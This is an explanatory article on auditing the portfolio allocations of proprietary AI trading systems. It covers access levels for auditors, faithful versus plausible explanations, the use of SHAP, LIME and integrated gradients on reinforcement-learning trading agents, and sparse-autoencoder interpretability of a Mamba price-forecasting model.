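# Explaining and auditing the asset allocations of proprietary AI trading systems

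## What counts as the reason for a trading system's position

An AI trading system is software that decides what to buy and sell in a financial market, and in what amounts, with little or no human involvement in each decision. Banks, hedge funds and asset managers use these systems to trade shares, currencies, derivatives and other assets. IOSCO, the international organisation of securities regulators, surveyed its members for a March 2025 report on AI in capital markets. Of the 30 that answered, 63% had seen AI used in algorithmic trading or expected to see it soon, and 60% said the same of automated advice and asset management. Industry respondents to a parallel survey reported much lower use, at 8% for algorithmic trading and market making and 14% for portfolio management. Regulators could answer yes after seeing a single firm use AI, which helps explain the gap.

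The owners of proprietary AI trading systems usually keep the model, data and code secret. When a position loses a lot of money, looks like manipulation or puzzles a client, people ask why the system took it. That question has more than one answer, and each comes from a different part of the system.

### Weights, policies and rewards

An explanation of a trading system's position has to account for its allocation, which is the full set of its portfolio weights. A portfolio weight is the share of the portfolio's money held in one asset. In *Markowitz Portfolio Construction at Seventy* (Boyd, Johansson and colleagues, 2024), a weight of 0.05 means that 5% of the portfolio's value is in the asset, and a weight of −0.01 means a short position, a bet on a falling price, worth 1% of the portfolio. Cash has its own weight, set so that all the weights sum to one.

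A policy is the rule that turns what the system observes into portfolio weights or orders. It can be a few lines of arithmetic. Often it is a neural network, a long chain of simple calculations whose internal numbers, the parameters, nobody sets by hand. (Engineers call these numbers weights too, which invites confusion.)

Reinforcement learning is one way of setting them. Guan and Liu (2021), in *Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Portfolio Management*, give a typical version for shares. At the start of each period the policy receives a state: a table of features for every stock, plus an estimate of how the stocks' returns move together. Its action is the list of portfolio weights for that period. When the period ends, the program computes a reward, a single number,

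r(t) = ln( w(t) · y(t) ),

where w(t) is the list of weights and y(t) lists each stock's new price divided by its old one. A portfolio that grew by 2% earns a reward of ln 1.02, or about 0.0198. Training repeats this over historical data and shifts the parameters towards actions that brought more reward than a running estimate had predicted.

The reward function is part of the written objective, which is whatever the developers told the system to pursue, including instructions, constraints and risk limits. The reward function has no term for rising stocks, oil prices or how many companies to hold, so if the trained policy favours last month's winners, that preference was learned. The written objective can also differ from the stated aim. Guan and Liu describe the task as a trade-off between return and variance, but they train on the logarithm of growth, with no separate penalty for variance.

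### From data to order

Many systems divide the work among several stages. *From Deep Learning to LLMs* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual sequence for strategies that try to beat the market: data processing, prediction, portfolio optimisation and order execution. A monitor runs alongside these stages, measuring the portfolio's risks and feeding new constraints to the optimiser.

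Prediction is the stage that firms most naturally hand to machine learning. A model fitted to past data produces an expected return or a volatility for each asset. This is not yet a decision, as Cao and colleagues point out, because a forecast does not fix how much money to commit. The optimiser does that, and its formula is normally hand-written. The standard one descends from Harry Markowitz's work of 1952 and picks the weights w that maximise

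μᵀw − γ wᵀΣw,

where μ holds the forecast returns, Σ describes how the returns vary together, and γ is the investor's aversion to risk, a number that people choose. People also write the limits. Boyd and colleagues give as examples a ceiling of 15% on any one asset and a rule that no trade may exceed 5% of the asset's trading volume. Execution then splits large orders into small ones so as not to push the price, and here firms use both hand-written schedules and learned ones.

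A reinforcement-learning agent can combine the forecast and the optimiser in one network, but hand-written stages tend to remain around it. *TradingMoE* (2026), a study of a learned trading system, passes the output of every active method it compares through one fixed conversion. This conversion turns a forecast of +0.2% or more into a purchase and one of −0.2% or less into a short sale. It then keeps only the five largest positions, caps each at 20% of the portfolio, and breaks ties in size by the order of the ticker symbols. A stock can therefore be missing from the portfolio because of its ticker, and studying the network would not reveal this.

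In an invented example, a model forecasts that a stock will return 3% more than cash. The stock's volatility, σ, is 25%, its returns are independent of the rest of the portfolio, and the firm has set the risk-aversion parameter γ to 4. For this stock, the Markowitz formula reduces to w = μ / (2γσ²), which gives 0.03 / 0.5, or 6% of the portfolio. A hand-written cap then cuts the holding to 4%. The fund owns the stock instead of shorting it because the model's forecast is positive, but the cap determines the size of the holding.

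An analyst who has the optimiser can make this split exact. *Signal-wise performance attribution for constrained portfolio optimisation* (Durin, 2014) reviews the method, which adds one term to the optimiser's equation for each binding constraint. In the example the equation becomes 2γσ²w = μ − λ, where λ, the cap's shadow price, is the amount of forecast return that the cap in effect cancels. Here λ is one percentage point, and the 4% holding is the sum of 6% from the forecast and −2% from the cap.

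Outsiders who see only holdings and returns must use regression, a statistical fit of the portfolio to likely signals. Durin cites a favourable case in which three known signals accounted for 87% of the variation, but warns that under constraints the unexplained part can grow until hardly any conclusion is possible. The example shows why, since a forecast of 2% with no cap would also produce a holding of 4%, and the holding alone cannot distinguish the two explanations. This is a failure of identifiability, meaning that the data fit several explanations equally well, and it is quite general. *Robust Asset Allocation for Robo-Advisors* (2019) restates a known result that a portfolio optimised under weight limits matches an unconstrained one computed from a different risk matrix. It also treats constraints as the personal views of the analyst who adds them, and calls the outcome "a handmade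 solution".

### Four questions in one

Someone who asks why a system holds a position may want to know which inputs affected it. An attribution divides the credit for one output among the inputs, often using Shapley values, a method from game theory. The analyst has to choose which output to attribute. If the forecast in the example slips from 3% to 2.9%, the optimiser's figure falls from 6% to 5.8%, but the final holding does not change. Attributions of the forecast and the holding will differ here, and both can be correct.

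The questioner may instead want to know what the developers intended. Anyone the firm allows to read the reward function, the value of γ, the cap and any written instructions can learn this from them. These do not show what rule the policy learned in training. A policy rewarded for growth may have learned to buy recent winners, because recent winners did well in the training data. One position is not enough to identify such a rule. An examiner has to run the policy on many inputs, including some that never occurred, or fit a surrogate model, which is a simpler, human-readable model that imitates the complex one.

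Events can also be part of the reason for a position. A trader may have overridden the system, a data feed may have failed, or somebody may have altered a parameter overnight. IOSCO issued a toolkit for supervisors on 25 May 2026 (Mondo Visione, *IOSCO Publishes AI Supervisory Toolkit*, 2026). According to a summary on the legal site Mondaq, it distinguishes systems whose output a person uses at discretion, systems that act only once a person approves, systems that act unless a person objects, and systems that act alone. Wherever approval is necessary, the person who gave it is part of the cause, and that part can be explained from records but not from the model. A replay runs the recorded model again on the recorded inputs. If the log has a forecast of 3% and the replay gives 1%, either the record is incomplete or something intervened.

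### What an auditor may see

Which of these questions an examiner can answer depends on access.

| What the examiner has | What it can settle about the 4% holding |
|---|---|
| Trades only | The size and timing of the position; a cap and a weaker forecast fit equally well |
| Queries to the model | How the holding responds to changed inputs, including a flat stretch at 4% |
| Logs | The 3% forecast, the 6% target and the cut to 4%, as the firm recorded them, with any approvals |
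| Parameters, code and training data | The line of code that sets the cap, the reward function, and the results of experiments inside the network |

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes four kinds of access an auditor can have to AI systems in general. Black-box access lets the auditor choose inputs and observe outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, and white-box access gives full access to the model, including the ability to retrain it. Outside-the-box access covers code, documentation, training data and the developer's own test results. Someone who sees only a system's trades has less than black-box access, because a market observer cannot choose the system's inputs and seldom knows them all.

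Black-box queries do not let an auditor study a system's components separately, which matters a good deal in trading. Casper and colleagues mention filters on a model's inputs and outputs, and a position cap is one such filter. An auditor who queried the whole system would see the holding rise with better news and then stop at 4%, but could not tell from this whether somebody wrote a cap or the network learned a plateau in training. The auditor could usually find out from logs of the intermediate figures, and certainly from the code.

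Auditors can also be more confident in their conclusions when they have more access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for audits of leading AI developers, rates a few weeks of work through a query interface as limited assurance and requires several years of white-box access for high assurance.

### Secrecy and opacity

Trading firms have a reason to refuse such access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that, resource limits aside, the stronger an auditor's access, the closer the auditor comes to being able to rebuild the system. A rebuilt trading system competes with the original for the same profits. *AlphaX* (2025), a paper on a Brazilian stock-picking strategy, calls this mechanism "vanishing alpha", where alpha means returns above the market's. As more investors trade on a pattern, prices adjust sooner and the gain disappears. The paper cites Gregory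 Zuckerman's book on the hedge-fund founder Jim Simons, whose firm made employees sign thirty-page nondisclosure agreements that bound them even in retirement.

The effect of disclosure on a strategy's returns is hard to measure. *What Useful Alphas?* (2026) cites earlier research in which the returns of published strategies fell by about half after publication. In its own comparison, returns in large stocks alone after 2005 were about 85% lower than returns across all stocks up to 2005. That gap reflects both the later period and the restriction to large stocks, and the paper attributes the weaker returns of the later period to cheaper and faster trading as well as to publication. Neither figure isolates the effect of copying. *Return-Decay Residuals and Tail-Risk Forecasting* (2025) points out that changes in risk, trading costs or the sample of stocks can produce the same decline, as can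 chance.

A lawsuit shows how much money can be at stake when trading profits fall, and how hard it is to prove the cause. In April 2024 the trading firm Jane Street sued the hedge fund Millennium and two of its own former traders over a strategy for Indian options. According to its *Amended Complaint*, Jane Street had spent years and capital developing the strategy. BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported that profits from the strategy had halved in March, after the traders left, and that the firm argued only a competitor using the same strategy could explain the drop. One of the traders replied that the pair had made about $4 million for Millennium by mid-April, according to a later BNN Bloomberg (2024) report, while Jane Street claimed to have lost more than $150 million. Bloomberg Law's *Jane Street’s India Profits Complicate Fight With Millennium* (2024) covered the defence lawyers' further argument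 that Jane Street's India options team had posted record results in the months after the departures. The parties settled that December on undisclosed terms, according to Bloomberg Law's *Jane Street-Millennium Trade Secrets Fight Ends in Settlement* (2024), so the court never ruled on what had caused the drop.

Secrecy is the owner's choice, and a court or a disclosure law can override it, but opacity can remain even after the firm has opened every file. An auditor can read all of a network's parameters, but they are numbers, not written rules such as "buy recent winners", so even an honest firm may have no good explanation to give. Guan and Liu start from this problem, since they had full access to their agent's policy but still needed a separate method to explain it. The IOSCO toolkit, in Mondaq's summary, also warns that systems which are hard to interpret may make it harder for a firm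 to spot unintended behaviour and diagnose the root causes of incidents.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

Suppose the fund tells a client that it holds the stock because the company's earnings are improving. The client may well be satisfied. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. The paper is about language-processing software, but the definitions also apply to trading systems.

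Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful by reading it, since anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. A useful explanation is not necessarily faithful either. They imagine a program that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with it, because the senseless punctuation highlights would make them distrust the wrong answers, but the highlights would have no connection to how the program reached its answers.

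A better test tries to refute the explanation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that a check must be able to do this, and cites a 2018 finding that some methods give the same explanations after researchers scramble the model's parameters, so those explanations reveal nothing about the model. For the earnings story, the examiner can rerun the model on the same day's data with worse earnings. If the forecast does not change, the story was plausible but did not explain the forecast. If the forecast falls from 3% to 2.5% and the optimiser's figure drops to 5%, but the holding stays at 4%, then earnings partly explain the forecast but not the size of the holding.

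Many tests of this kind assume that each input contributes independently of the others, an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg note but do not endorse. Market data fit this assumption poorly. Earnings, prices and analysts' estimates tend to move together, so changing only one may produce data unlike those of any real day.

An explanation simpler than the model cannot be perfectly faithful, because it must leave out some information. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want researchers to measure faithfulness by degree, and to say for which models and inputs an explanation holds. An explanation that fits a trading system's policy on calm days may fail in a crash, when people are most likely to ask for one.

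Language models that trade can easily supply a stated rationale, a written reason for each trade. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argued that the way developers train such models favours convincing self-explanations over faithful ones. A rationale is another model output, so it needs the same test as the earnings story.

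## A five-stock reinforcement-learning agent explained by its inputs

A trading agent that turns prices into portfolio weights does not output reasons for its allocations, so an examiner has to infer the reasons from its inputs. In *Explainable post hoc portfolio management financial policy of a Deep Reinforcement Learning agent*, de-la-Rica-Escudero, Garrido-Merchán and Coronado-Vaca (2025) trained a small agent and explained its allocations with three standard tools. They had its parameters, its code and all the data. The article, published in PLOS ONE, revises their 2024 preprint of the same title.

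The agent divides its money among Apple, Adobe, Alibaba, Sony, Visa and cash. It receives only the previous day's opening, high, low and closing price of each stock, 20 numbers in all, so it has no news, company accounts or trading volumes. The researchers trained it on data from 2015 and 2016 and let it trade through 2017. They trained it with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning method that limits how far a single update can move the policy.

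Feature importance, the simplest of the tools, ranks the inputs by their overall influence on the output. Apple's closing price ranked first, Adobe's opening price second, and Adobe's daily high last. De-la-Rica-Escudero and colleagues infer a lot from such rankings. They write, for example, that when Visa's price spiked on a volatile day, the agent cut its holding because it anticipated a correction. An importance ranking cannot support that explanation because it doesn't show whether an input pushes the output up or down. It would look the same for an agent that bought more Visa after every spike.

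The agent's weights are also close to an equal split, which leaves little to explain. In the article's worked examples, Apple has its maximum weight of 21%, and Adobe has 16%. An equal split among six assets would put 16.7% in each.

### A random forest in place of the policy

SHAP and LIME, the other two tools, explain single decisions. Both work by submitting inputs to a model and reading the outputs, so the researchers could have run them on the policy network itself. Instead, they saved the agent's states and actions at every training step and later used these pairs "to create explainability models". In their check on the SHAP results, the model is a random forest, which averages the answers of many decision trees. The researchers fitted it to the saved pairs, so SHAP explained a surrogate for the policy network. The article mentions the forest only in connection with SHAP and does not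 specify which model LIME and the importance ranking examined.

A surrogate can stand in for the policy only if it produces nearly the same weights, and de-la-Rica-Escudero and colleagues don't report how closely the forest does this. Average error would be a poor measure, because a surrogate that assigned 16.7% to every asset every day would miss Apple's maximum by only about four percentage points while containing no information about the agent. A more useful measure is the share of the day-to-day movement in the weights that the forest reproduces on days not used to fit it.

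Another problem is that the log was recorded during training, while the policy was still changing and PPO was trying random variations on its actions. A forest fitted to every step imitates a blend of the early policy and the finished one. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, treat this as a basic difficulty of the field, because explanations have to change when the policy does and data gathered under one policy may misrepresent another. They train a separate network to estimate the attributions and keep updating it along with the policy. They prove that its estimates can be exact, given a flexible enough network and perfect training, but only for states that the policy visits, so the guarantee does not cover a market crash that never occurred in the data.

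The Madrid researchers checked that their SHAP results were repeatable by running the calculation 50 times with different random seeds. They found a variance between runs below 10⁻⁷ and concluded that the method was "consistent and robust". If the values are in units of portfolio weight, runs typically differed by about 0.03 percentage points or less. The test doesn't show whether the explanations are faithful to the policy, because all fifty forests could produce similar results and still differ from the policy they approximate.

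### Dividing twelve percentage points

SHAP is a way of estimating Shapley values. The game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 for dividing a joint payoff among the players who earned it. Here the inputs are the players and the portfolio weight is the payoff. Suppose an invented policy has two inputs, A and B, and gives Apple these weights:

| Inputs known | Apple's weight |
|---|---|
| Neither | 20% |
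| A only | 26% |
| B only | 22% |
| Both | 32% |

Together, inputs A and B contribute 12 percentage points. If A is added first, it contributes 6 points and B then contributes another 6. If B is added first, it contributes 2 points and A then contributes 10. An input's Shapley value is its average contribution over the possible orders, so A's is (6 + 10)/2 = 8 points and B's is (2 + 6)/2 = 4.

For any number of inputs n, the general formula, as Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025) set it out in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, is

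φᵢ = Σ [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C with i) − v(C) ],

where the sum runs over every group C of inputs that leaves out input i, |C| is the size of the group, and v(C) is the output when only the inputs in C are known. The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the members of C come before i.

Shapley proved that this is the only division that meets four conditions. The credits add up to the whole change. Inputs that contribute equally to every group get equal credit, and an input that never changes the output gets none. Mixing two games in fixed proportions mixes their credits in the same proportions. The results can still be surprising, as in Beechey and colleagues' example of a parliament with parties of 49, 49 and 2 seats. Any two parties can pass a bill and no party can do so alone, so each gets a third of the credit. Similarly, an input to a trading model that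 looks minor can get a large share of the credit if it often tips the decision.

The number of groups doubles with each added input, so the agent's 20 prices give 1,048,576 groups. SHAP programs therefore estimate the sum from samples or use shortcuts for particular kinds of model. Such shortcuts exist for decision trees, which may be why the researchers chose a forest.

### What "neither input" means

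A neural network cannot run with an input missing, so the analyst has to substitute a value for it. The 20% in the table's first row depends on that substitute. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight versions of the Shapley value that differ in how they choose it. Some use a fixed number, such as zero or the average, and some use random draws from past data. The conditional version draws from past cases that resemble the present one in the known inputs.

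The choice of baseline can change an input's credit from positive to negative. Suppose the analyst of the invented policy replaces missing inputs with data from a rally, during which the policy held 30% in Apple. The four weights might then be 30% with neither input, 28% with only A, 34% with only B and still 32% with both. B still gets 4 points, but A's credit falls from 8 points to −2. Both calculations are correct. The original explains why the weight is 32% instead of the usual 20%, while the new one explains why it is 32% instead of the rally's 30%. An attribution is therefore incomplete without a stated baseline, and a firm that can choose the baseline afterwards could make an embarrassing input look harmless.

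For their charts, de-la-Rica-Escudero and colleagues used the model's average output over the dataset. They call this output a "logit", which normally means a raw score that a network later converts into a weight. If the charts show how inputs affect these scores, they may mislead readers who want to know how inputs affect the weights. Because the weights must sum to one, an input that raises Alibaba's score lowers Apple's weight even when Apple's score stays the same.

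Beechey and colleagues show how much these assumptions matter with the example of a self-driving car at a junction, where a road sign gives the direction and distance of its destination. One version of the car follows the direction, and turns at random if the direction is hidden. Another turns right if either the direction "right" or the distance "10 miles" is visible. Both always turn right when the whole sign is visible, but the direction gets all the credit in the first car, 0.5 in probability, while the direction and the distance get 0.25 each in the second. To avoid guessing how an agent would act with some inputs missing, Beechey and colleagues average the policy's actions over the situations the agent actually encounters that match the known inputs.

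### Four prices that move together

A stock's opening, high, low and closing prices on a given day are nearly equal. Suppose a policy uses only Apple's close, and Apple's high always moves in step with it. If the analyst fills in missing inputs with random draws, the close gets all 12 points of credit and the high gets none, which correctly describes the policy's formula. If the analyst fills them in from similar days, each gets 6, because the high is enough to work out the close. If all four prices moved in step, this method would give each 3 points, and a stock whose price alone determines the policy's output could appear as four unimportant inputs.

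Beechey and colleagues mostly use the version that draws on similar situations, though they report the counterargument that an input the model never uses should get an attribution of zero. But random draws of price data can produce a day on which the high is below the low. Training did not prepare the policy for such a day, so its output there may be close to arbitrary, yet the attribution still includes it.

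Fitting a surrogate adds to the instability. A forest can split on Apple's open or its close and reproduce the log almost equally well, so two equally accurate forests may credit different columns. More of the same data will not fix this identifiability problem. An examiner has to run the policy itself on inputs where the open and close diverge. In the five-stock study, the most important of the four prices differed from company to company, which the researchers took as a sign that the agent adapts to each asset. The differences may only reflect which near-duplicate the forest happened to use. The researchers could have avoided much of the problem by treating each stock's four prices as one player.

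### LIME and a number with two readings

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, explains one decision by approximating how the model behaves close to it. It makes many slightly altered copies of the day's inputs and gets the model's output for each. It then fits a simple formula, usually a straight-line one, to the results, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original, and uses the formula's coefficients as the explanation.

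LIME and SHAP can disagree about the same policy without either being wrong. Suppose Apple's weight in per cent is 20 + 6a + 2b + 4ab, where a and b run smoothly from 0 (input absent) to 1 (input present). This formula reproduces the table above. When both inputs are present, a small change in a moves the weight at a rate of 10, and a small change in b moves it at a rate of 6. LIME would give roughly these rates, whereas SHAP gives 8 and 4. LIME's figures suit a client who asks what would make the system sell, and SHAP's suit one who asks how the position came to differ from normal.

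LIME attributed Apple's maximum weight of 21% to five prices: Visa's high, Alibaba's close, Apple's open, Adobe's close and Alibaba's low. The PLOS ONE article describes Visa's high as the largest contribution, "with a value of 1.02", and gives 0.96 for Alibaba's close. In the preprint by de la Rica Escudero and colleagues, these two numbers are the values of the inputs.

The preprint's reading is almost certainly right. A contribution of 1.02 to a portfolio weight would be 102 percentage points, far more than the 21% it is supposed to explain, and the article reports no significant negative contributions to offset it. The researchers had divided all the prices by a closing price, which tends to produce numbers near 1, so the 1.02 that the journal version presents as the strongest reason for holding Apple was probably Visa's scaled price.

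### News that the agent never saw

De-la-Rica-Escudero and colleagues illustrate SHAP with an imaginary investor who notices that Alibaba's opening price on the previous day raised Apple's weight. The investor finds this odd, but then remembers that good news about Alibaba's quarterly results had lifted technology shares in general. The researchers take this as a sign that the model "understands broader market trends".

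The agent had no access to news. Good results could affect its weights only through prices, and it would have chosen the same weights if a takeover rumour had produced those prices. Its state contained only one day's prices, so it could not see whether Alibaba had risen over the past week. The attribution supports a narrower claim, that in the forest, and relative to the average, that Alibaba price went with a higher weight for Apple. The investor supplied the rest of the explanation from memory. The explanation is plausible in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense, but the study does not test whether it is faithful.

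The same chart also fits more mundane explanations. When a stock climbs steadily through a year, its price indicates the date, so the agent may simply have used a high Alibaba price as a sign that it was late in 2017. The inputs may also have leaked future prices, because the researchers divided each price by the stock's closing price on the last day of the dataset. If that day was the end of the trading year, an input of 0.80 meant that the stock would finish 25% higher, which no real trader could know. A SHAP chart would show a price with this leak as an important input without showing why. An auditor would find the leak by reading the documents and code that describe how the data was prepared, without needing an attribution method.

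### Integrated gradients and a model with hindsight

Before this study, Guan and Liu had explained two agents that traded the 30 stocks of the Dow Jones index. They used integrated gradients, a method that needs access to the inside of the network. It starts from a baseline input x′, moves in a straight line to the real input x, and adds up how sensitive the output F is to each input along the way:

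IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + z(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dz.

For the formula 20 + 6a + 2b + 4ab, the sensitivity to a is 6 + 4b, which averages 8 along the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The average sensitivity to b is 4, so integrated gradients agrees with the Shapley values here. The two methods can differ, however. If the weight were 20 + 12ab², neither input alone would change it, but both together would add 12 points. The Shapley values would be 6 points each, while integrated gradients would assign 4 to a and 8 to b, because the weight depends on the square of b.

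Guan and Liu used a baseline of zero for each of their four inputs, which were standard technical indicators computed from recent prices. Zero is a natural neutral value for some of these, but the relative strength index runs from 0 to 100, with a midpoint of 50. Unless they rescaled it, their baseline for that indicator was an extreme reading.

The output they attributed was the reward an agent could expect from its chosen weights, not the weights themselves. Beechey and colleagues distinguish explanations of an agent's behaviour from explanations of its outcomes and of predictions about those outcomes. In their car example, the sign decides which way the car turns, but both roads are equally long, so it has no effect on the distance travelled. An indicator could likewise switch a fund from one stock to another with the same expected return. The indicator would then strongly affect the allocation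 without affecting the expected reward.

To judge the attributions, Guan and Liu built a reference model using hindsight. For each day, they computed the best portfolio given the returns that followed, and fitted a linear formula linking that portfolio's results to the four indicators. They then correlated the agent's four attributions with the four reference figures, for a single day and for a 20-day average.

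| Method | One-day correlation | 20-day correlation | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO agent | 0.024 | 0.09 | 2.11 |
| A2C agent | 0.030 | 0.078 | 2.04 |
| Support vector machine | 0.034 | −0.006 | 1.53 |
| Linear regression | 0.055 | −0.03 | 0.592 |
| Random forest | 0.052 | −0.015 | 0.36 |
| Decision tree | 0.068 | −0.03 | 0.45 |

A2C is another reinforcement-learning method. The Sharpe ratio is the return above the risk-free rate per unit of volatility. The Dow Jones index had a Sharpe ratio of 2.0 over the same 14 months. The paper concludes that the agents did better than the conventional methods because they predicted better over several steps.

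The evidence for this is weak. A correlation of 0.09 corresponds to less than 1% of shared variation, each daily figure is based on only four pairs of numbers, and of the two agents only PPO passed a one-sided test at the 5% level. More importantly, the comparison measures how good the agent's forecasts are, which need not reflect how well the attributions describe the agent. Even a perfectly faithful explanation would score about zero for an agent that had no forecasting skill.

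### Summaries of a whole policy

A client may want to know a system's general investing style. Jingyuan Wang and four co-authors described this for AlphaStock, a stock-picking agent they presented in 2019. According to de-la-Rica-Escudero and colleagues, Wang's team ranked the inputs with neural networks and then ran a sensitivity analysis, which measures how the output responds when inputs change. They concluded that the agent picks stocks with high long-term growth, low volatility and high intrinsic value that have recently been undervalued.

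A sentence like this describes learned behaviour in words that an investment committee can discuss, but it averages over months in which the agent may behave differently. Suppose a recent fall in a stock's price raises its weight by 2 points in nine months out of ten, but lowers it by 10 points in the tenth, when markets panic. The average response is +0.8 points, so the agent would be summarised as "buys stocks that have recently fallen", although it does the opposite in a panic.

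Three of the researchers behind AlphaStock went on to build AlphaPortfolio with the economist Lin William Cong. According to Finadium's *Portfolio construction through deep reinforcement learning and interpretable AI*, the system optimises the portfolio's objective directly instead of forecasting returns first, and it achieved a Sharpe ratio above two on data outside its training set, with monthly rebalancing. The researchers interpret it through "economic distillation", fitting a surrogate model that economists can read. Guan and Liu objected that AlphaPortfolio's approach to explanation did not describe the agent's decisions in a proper financial context.

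A distilled model also needs a fidelity figure, which could measure how closely it reproduces the original's portfolio weights or how closely it matches the original's returns. A good score on returns can mislead, because two portfolios can earn the same return with different stocks. In that case, the distillation has found a simple strategy that works about as well, which is useful to know, but not the strategy the complex model uses. If the simple model does noticeably worse, the complex model's advantage comes from something the simple model leaves out.

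Surrogates can differ considerably from what they imitate, even when their makers measure them carefully. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues compared eight Shapley versions, training fast networks to imitate the slow calculation and checking how often the two agreed on the most important input. They agreed 90% of the time when the baseline was zero, 63% for the conditional version, which takes correlations between inputs into account, and 53% for a version that fills gaps with altered cases leading to a different decision. The latter two versions use more realistic fill-ins and were the hardest to approximate.

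Another approach is to start from a readable policy. In work from 2020, Bougie and Ichise gave an agent explicit rules before training. De-la-Rica-Escudero and colleagues, who describe this work, suggest applying their own tools to such an agent after training to see how the rules had changed. The developers' intentions would be explicit in the original rules, and any difference between those rules and the trained policy's behaviour would be something the agent had learned.

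### Predicting decisions the explanation has not covered

A reader should be able to use a faithful explanation to predict what the model will do in new situations. Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) test for this in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*. They trained three agents to play Crafter, an open-world video game, with different rewards. One was rewarded for finding diamonds, another for hoarding items, and the third's reward included a penalty for attacking monsters. In one scene, two of the agents take the same action under different learned rules, so an explanation based on general knowledge of the game would fit both agents without showing which rule each had learned.

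A language model reads each explanation and derives five predictions from it, each of the form "if this detail of the scene changes, the agent will do that". A program then makes each change and runs the agent, and the score is the share of predictions that come true.

| Source of the explanation | Score | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Raw output of standard tools, including SHAP | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Language model without tools | 0.14 | 0.99 |
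| Language model that puts the tools' output into prose | 0.17 | 0.99 |
| The same, after reflecting on its draft | 0.18 | 0.96 |
| The same, after testing its claims on the agent | 0.46 | 0.97 |

Splitting the draft into separate claims, changing the relevant detail to test each one, and dropping the claims that the agent's behaviour contradicted made the explanations more accurate. Turning attributions into good prose did not improve accuracy, and neither did asking the language model to reconsider. The scores are suitable for comparing methods but not as absolute grades, because each test is based on the explanation itself and a cautious explanation may lead to easier questions. Kim and colleagues did not check whether the explanations helped human readers predict the agent's behaviour any better.

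The researchers also found that a language model could score well on the test by using general knowledge of how such models usually behave. On three familiar datasets, about diabetes, credit and reoffending, the language model without tools scored 0.74, against 0.70 for the version that tested its claims and 0.5 for guessing. The advantage disappeared when the researchers removed each model's most important input and retrained it. The same problem exists in finance. Anyone who has read about momentum can say that a trading agent "buys recent winners" and will often be right without having examined it, so an explanation of a particular agent has to do better than that guess.

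The claim about Alibaba and Apple would be easy to test in this way. An examiner would take several days from 2017, raise all four Alibaba prices by 2% on each, leave the other inputs unchanged, and run the PPO network rather than the forest. If Apple's weight rose on most of those days, the claim would have some support, but the story about quarterly results would still have none. A cryptographic proof that a firm had calculated its SHAP values correctly would not replace this experiment, since the firm might have calculated them for the wrong model. The experiment would show only how the network's outputs respond to its inputs, so an examiner would have to look inside the network to learn what it computes in between.

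Attributions can also give their readers unearned confidence. In a study by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews. They saw a model's risk score and, except in a control condition, a chart of Shapley values. None of the eight versions of the chart made decisions reliably more accurate, but three raised the odds of greater reported confidence by about 50 to 60%. The cases involved fraud and other risks rather than portfolios, but the charts were of the same kind. The imaginary investor in the Alibaba story also ends up trusting the agent more.

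## Reading the internal workings of market-prediction models

Each layer of a neural network computes a set of numbers, its activations, and passes them to the next layer. An analyst who has the parameters can record the activations for any input, or overwrite some of them and run the rest of the network with the changed values. The field of mechanistic interpretability uses these records and edits to work out what a network computes between input and output. Most of its results concern language models. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Mamba's Selective Gate in Financial Markets*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) applied these methods to a network that forecasts share prices, and withdrew all five main findings of an earlier version of their paper.

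### What the gate does

Mamba is a network design for reading sequences. It takes one step of a series at a time and carries forward a hidden state, a block of numbers that summarises what it has read so far. At each step the selective gate, written Δ, sets how much of the old state to keep and how much of the new input to add:

h(t) = exp(Δ(t)·A) · h(t−1) + Δ(t)·B(t)·x(t),

where h is the state, x is the processed input for the day, and A and B come from training. A is negative, so a larger Δ shrinks the old state and gives the new input more weight. If A is −1 and Δ is 0.72, about 49% of the old state survives the step. The network recalculates Δ every day from that day's input, and an analyst can read the value directly. If Δ rose in every crash, one could say that the network shortens its memory in a crisis.

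Roy and colleagues trained a six-layer Mamba model with 5.7 million parameters on daily data from 2004 to 2025 for fifty large American companies. The model uses 60 trading days of inputs such as returns, volatility, momentum and economic series to forecast a stock's return over the next five days. The researchers wanted to know whether the gate and the hidden states distinguish bull, bear and sideways markets, which traders call regimes.

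### From activations to named features

A single activation rarely has a meaning of its own. Networks appear to store more concepts than they have activations, so each concept is spread across many activations, which it shares with other concepts. To separate the concepts, analysts train a second, smaller network called a sparse autoencoder.

In a made-up example, a layer has only two activations, (0.82, 1.26). The autoencoder has a dictionary of directions, usually many more than there are activations, but here only three: (0.6, 0.8), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Its encoder turns the activations into a sparse code, which gives each direction a strength, most of them zero. Here the code is (1.5, 0, 0). The decoder multiplies each direction by its strength and adds the results, giving the reconstruction (0.9, 1.2). Subtracting this from the activations leaves an error of (−0.08, 0.06).

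Training adjusts the encoder and the directions over many recorded activations h, with reconstructions ĥ, to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (a penalty on non-zero strengths).

A higher λ gives a sparser code and a worse reconstruction. Roy and colleagues used a variant without the penalty. It keeps the 32 largest strengths and sets the others to zero.

Each direction in the dictionary is a feature, identified at first only by a number. An analyst or a language model names it by looking at the inputs that activate it most and inferring what they have in common. A feature that is strong in October 2008 and March 2020 will probably be labeled "crisis". That label is based on a correlation. The network may compute the feature and never use it, or may use it as a measure of something else that is also high in a crisis.

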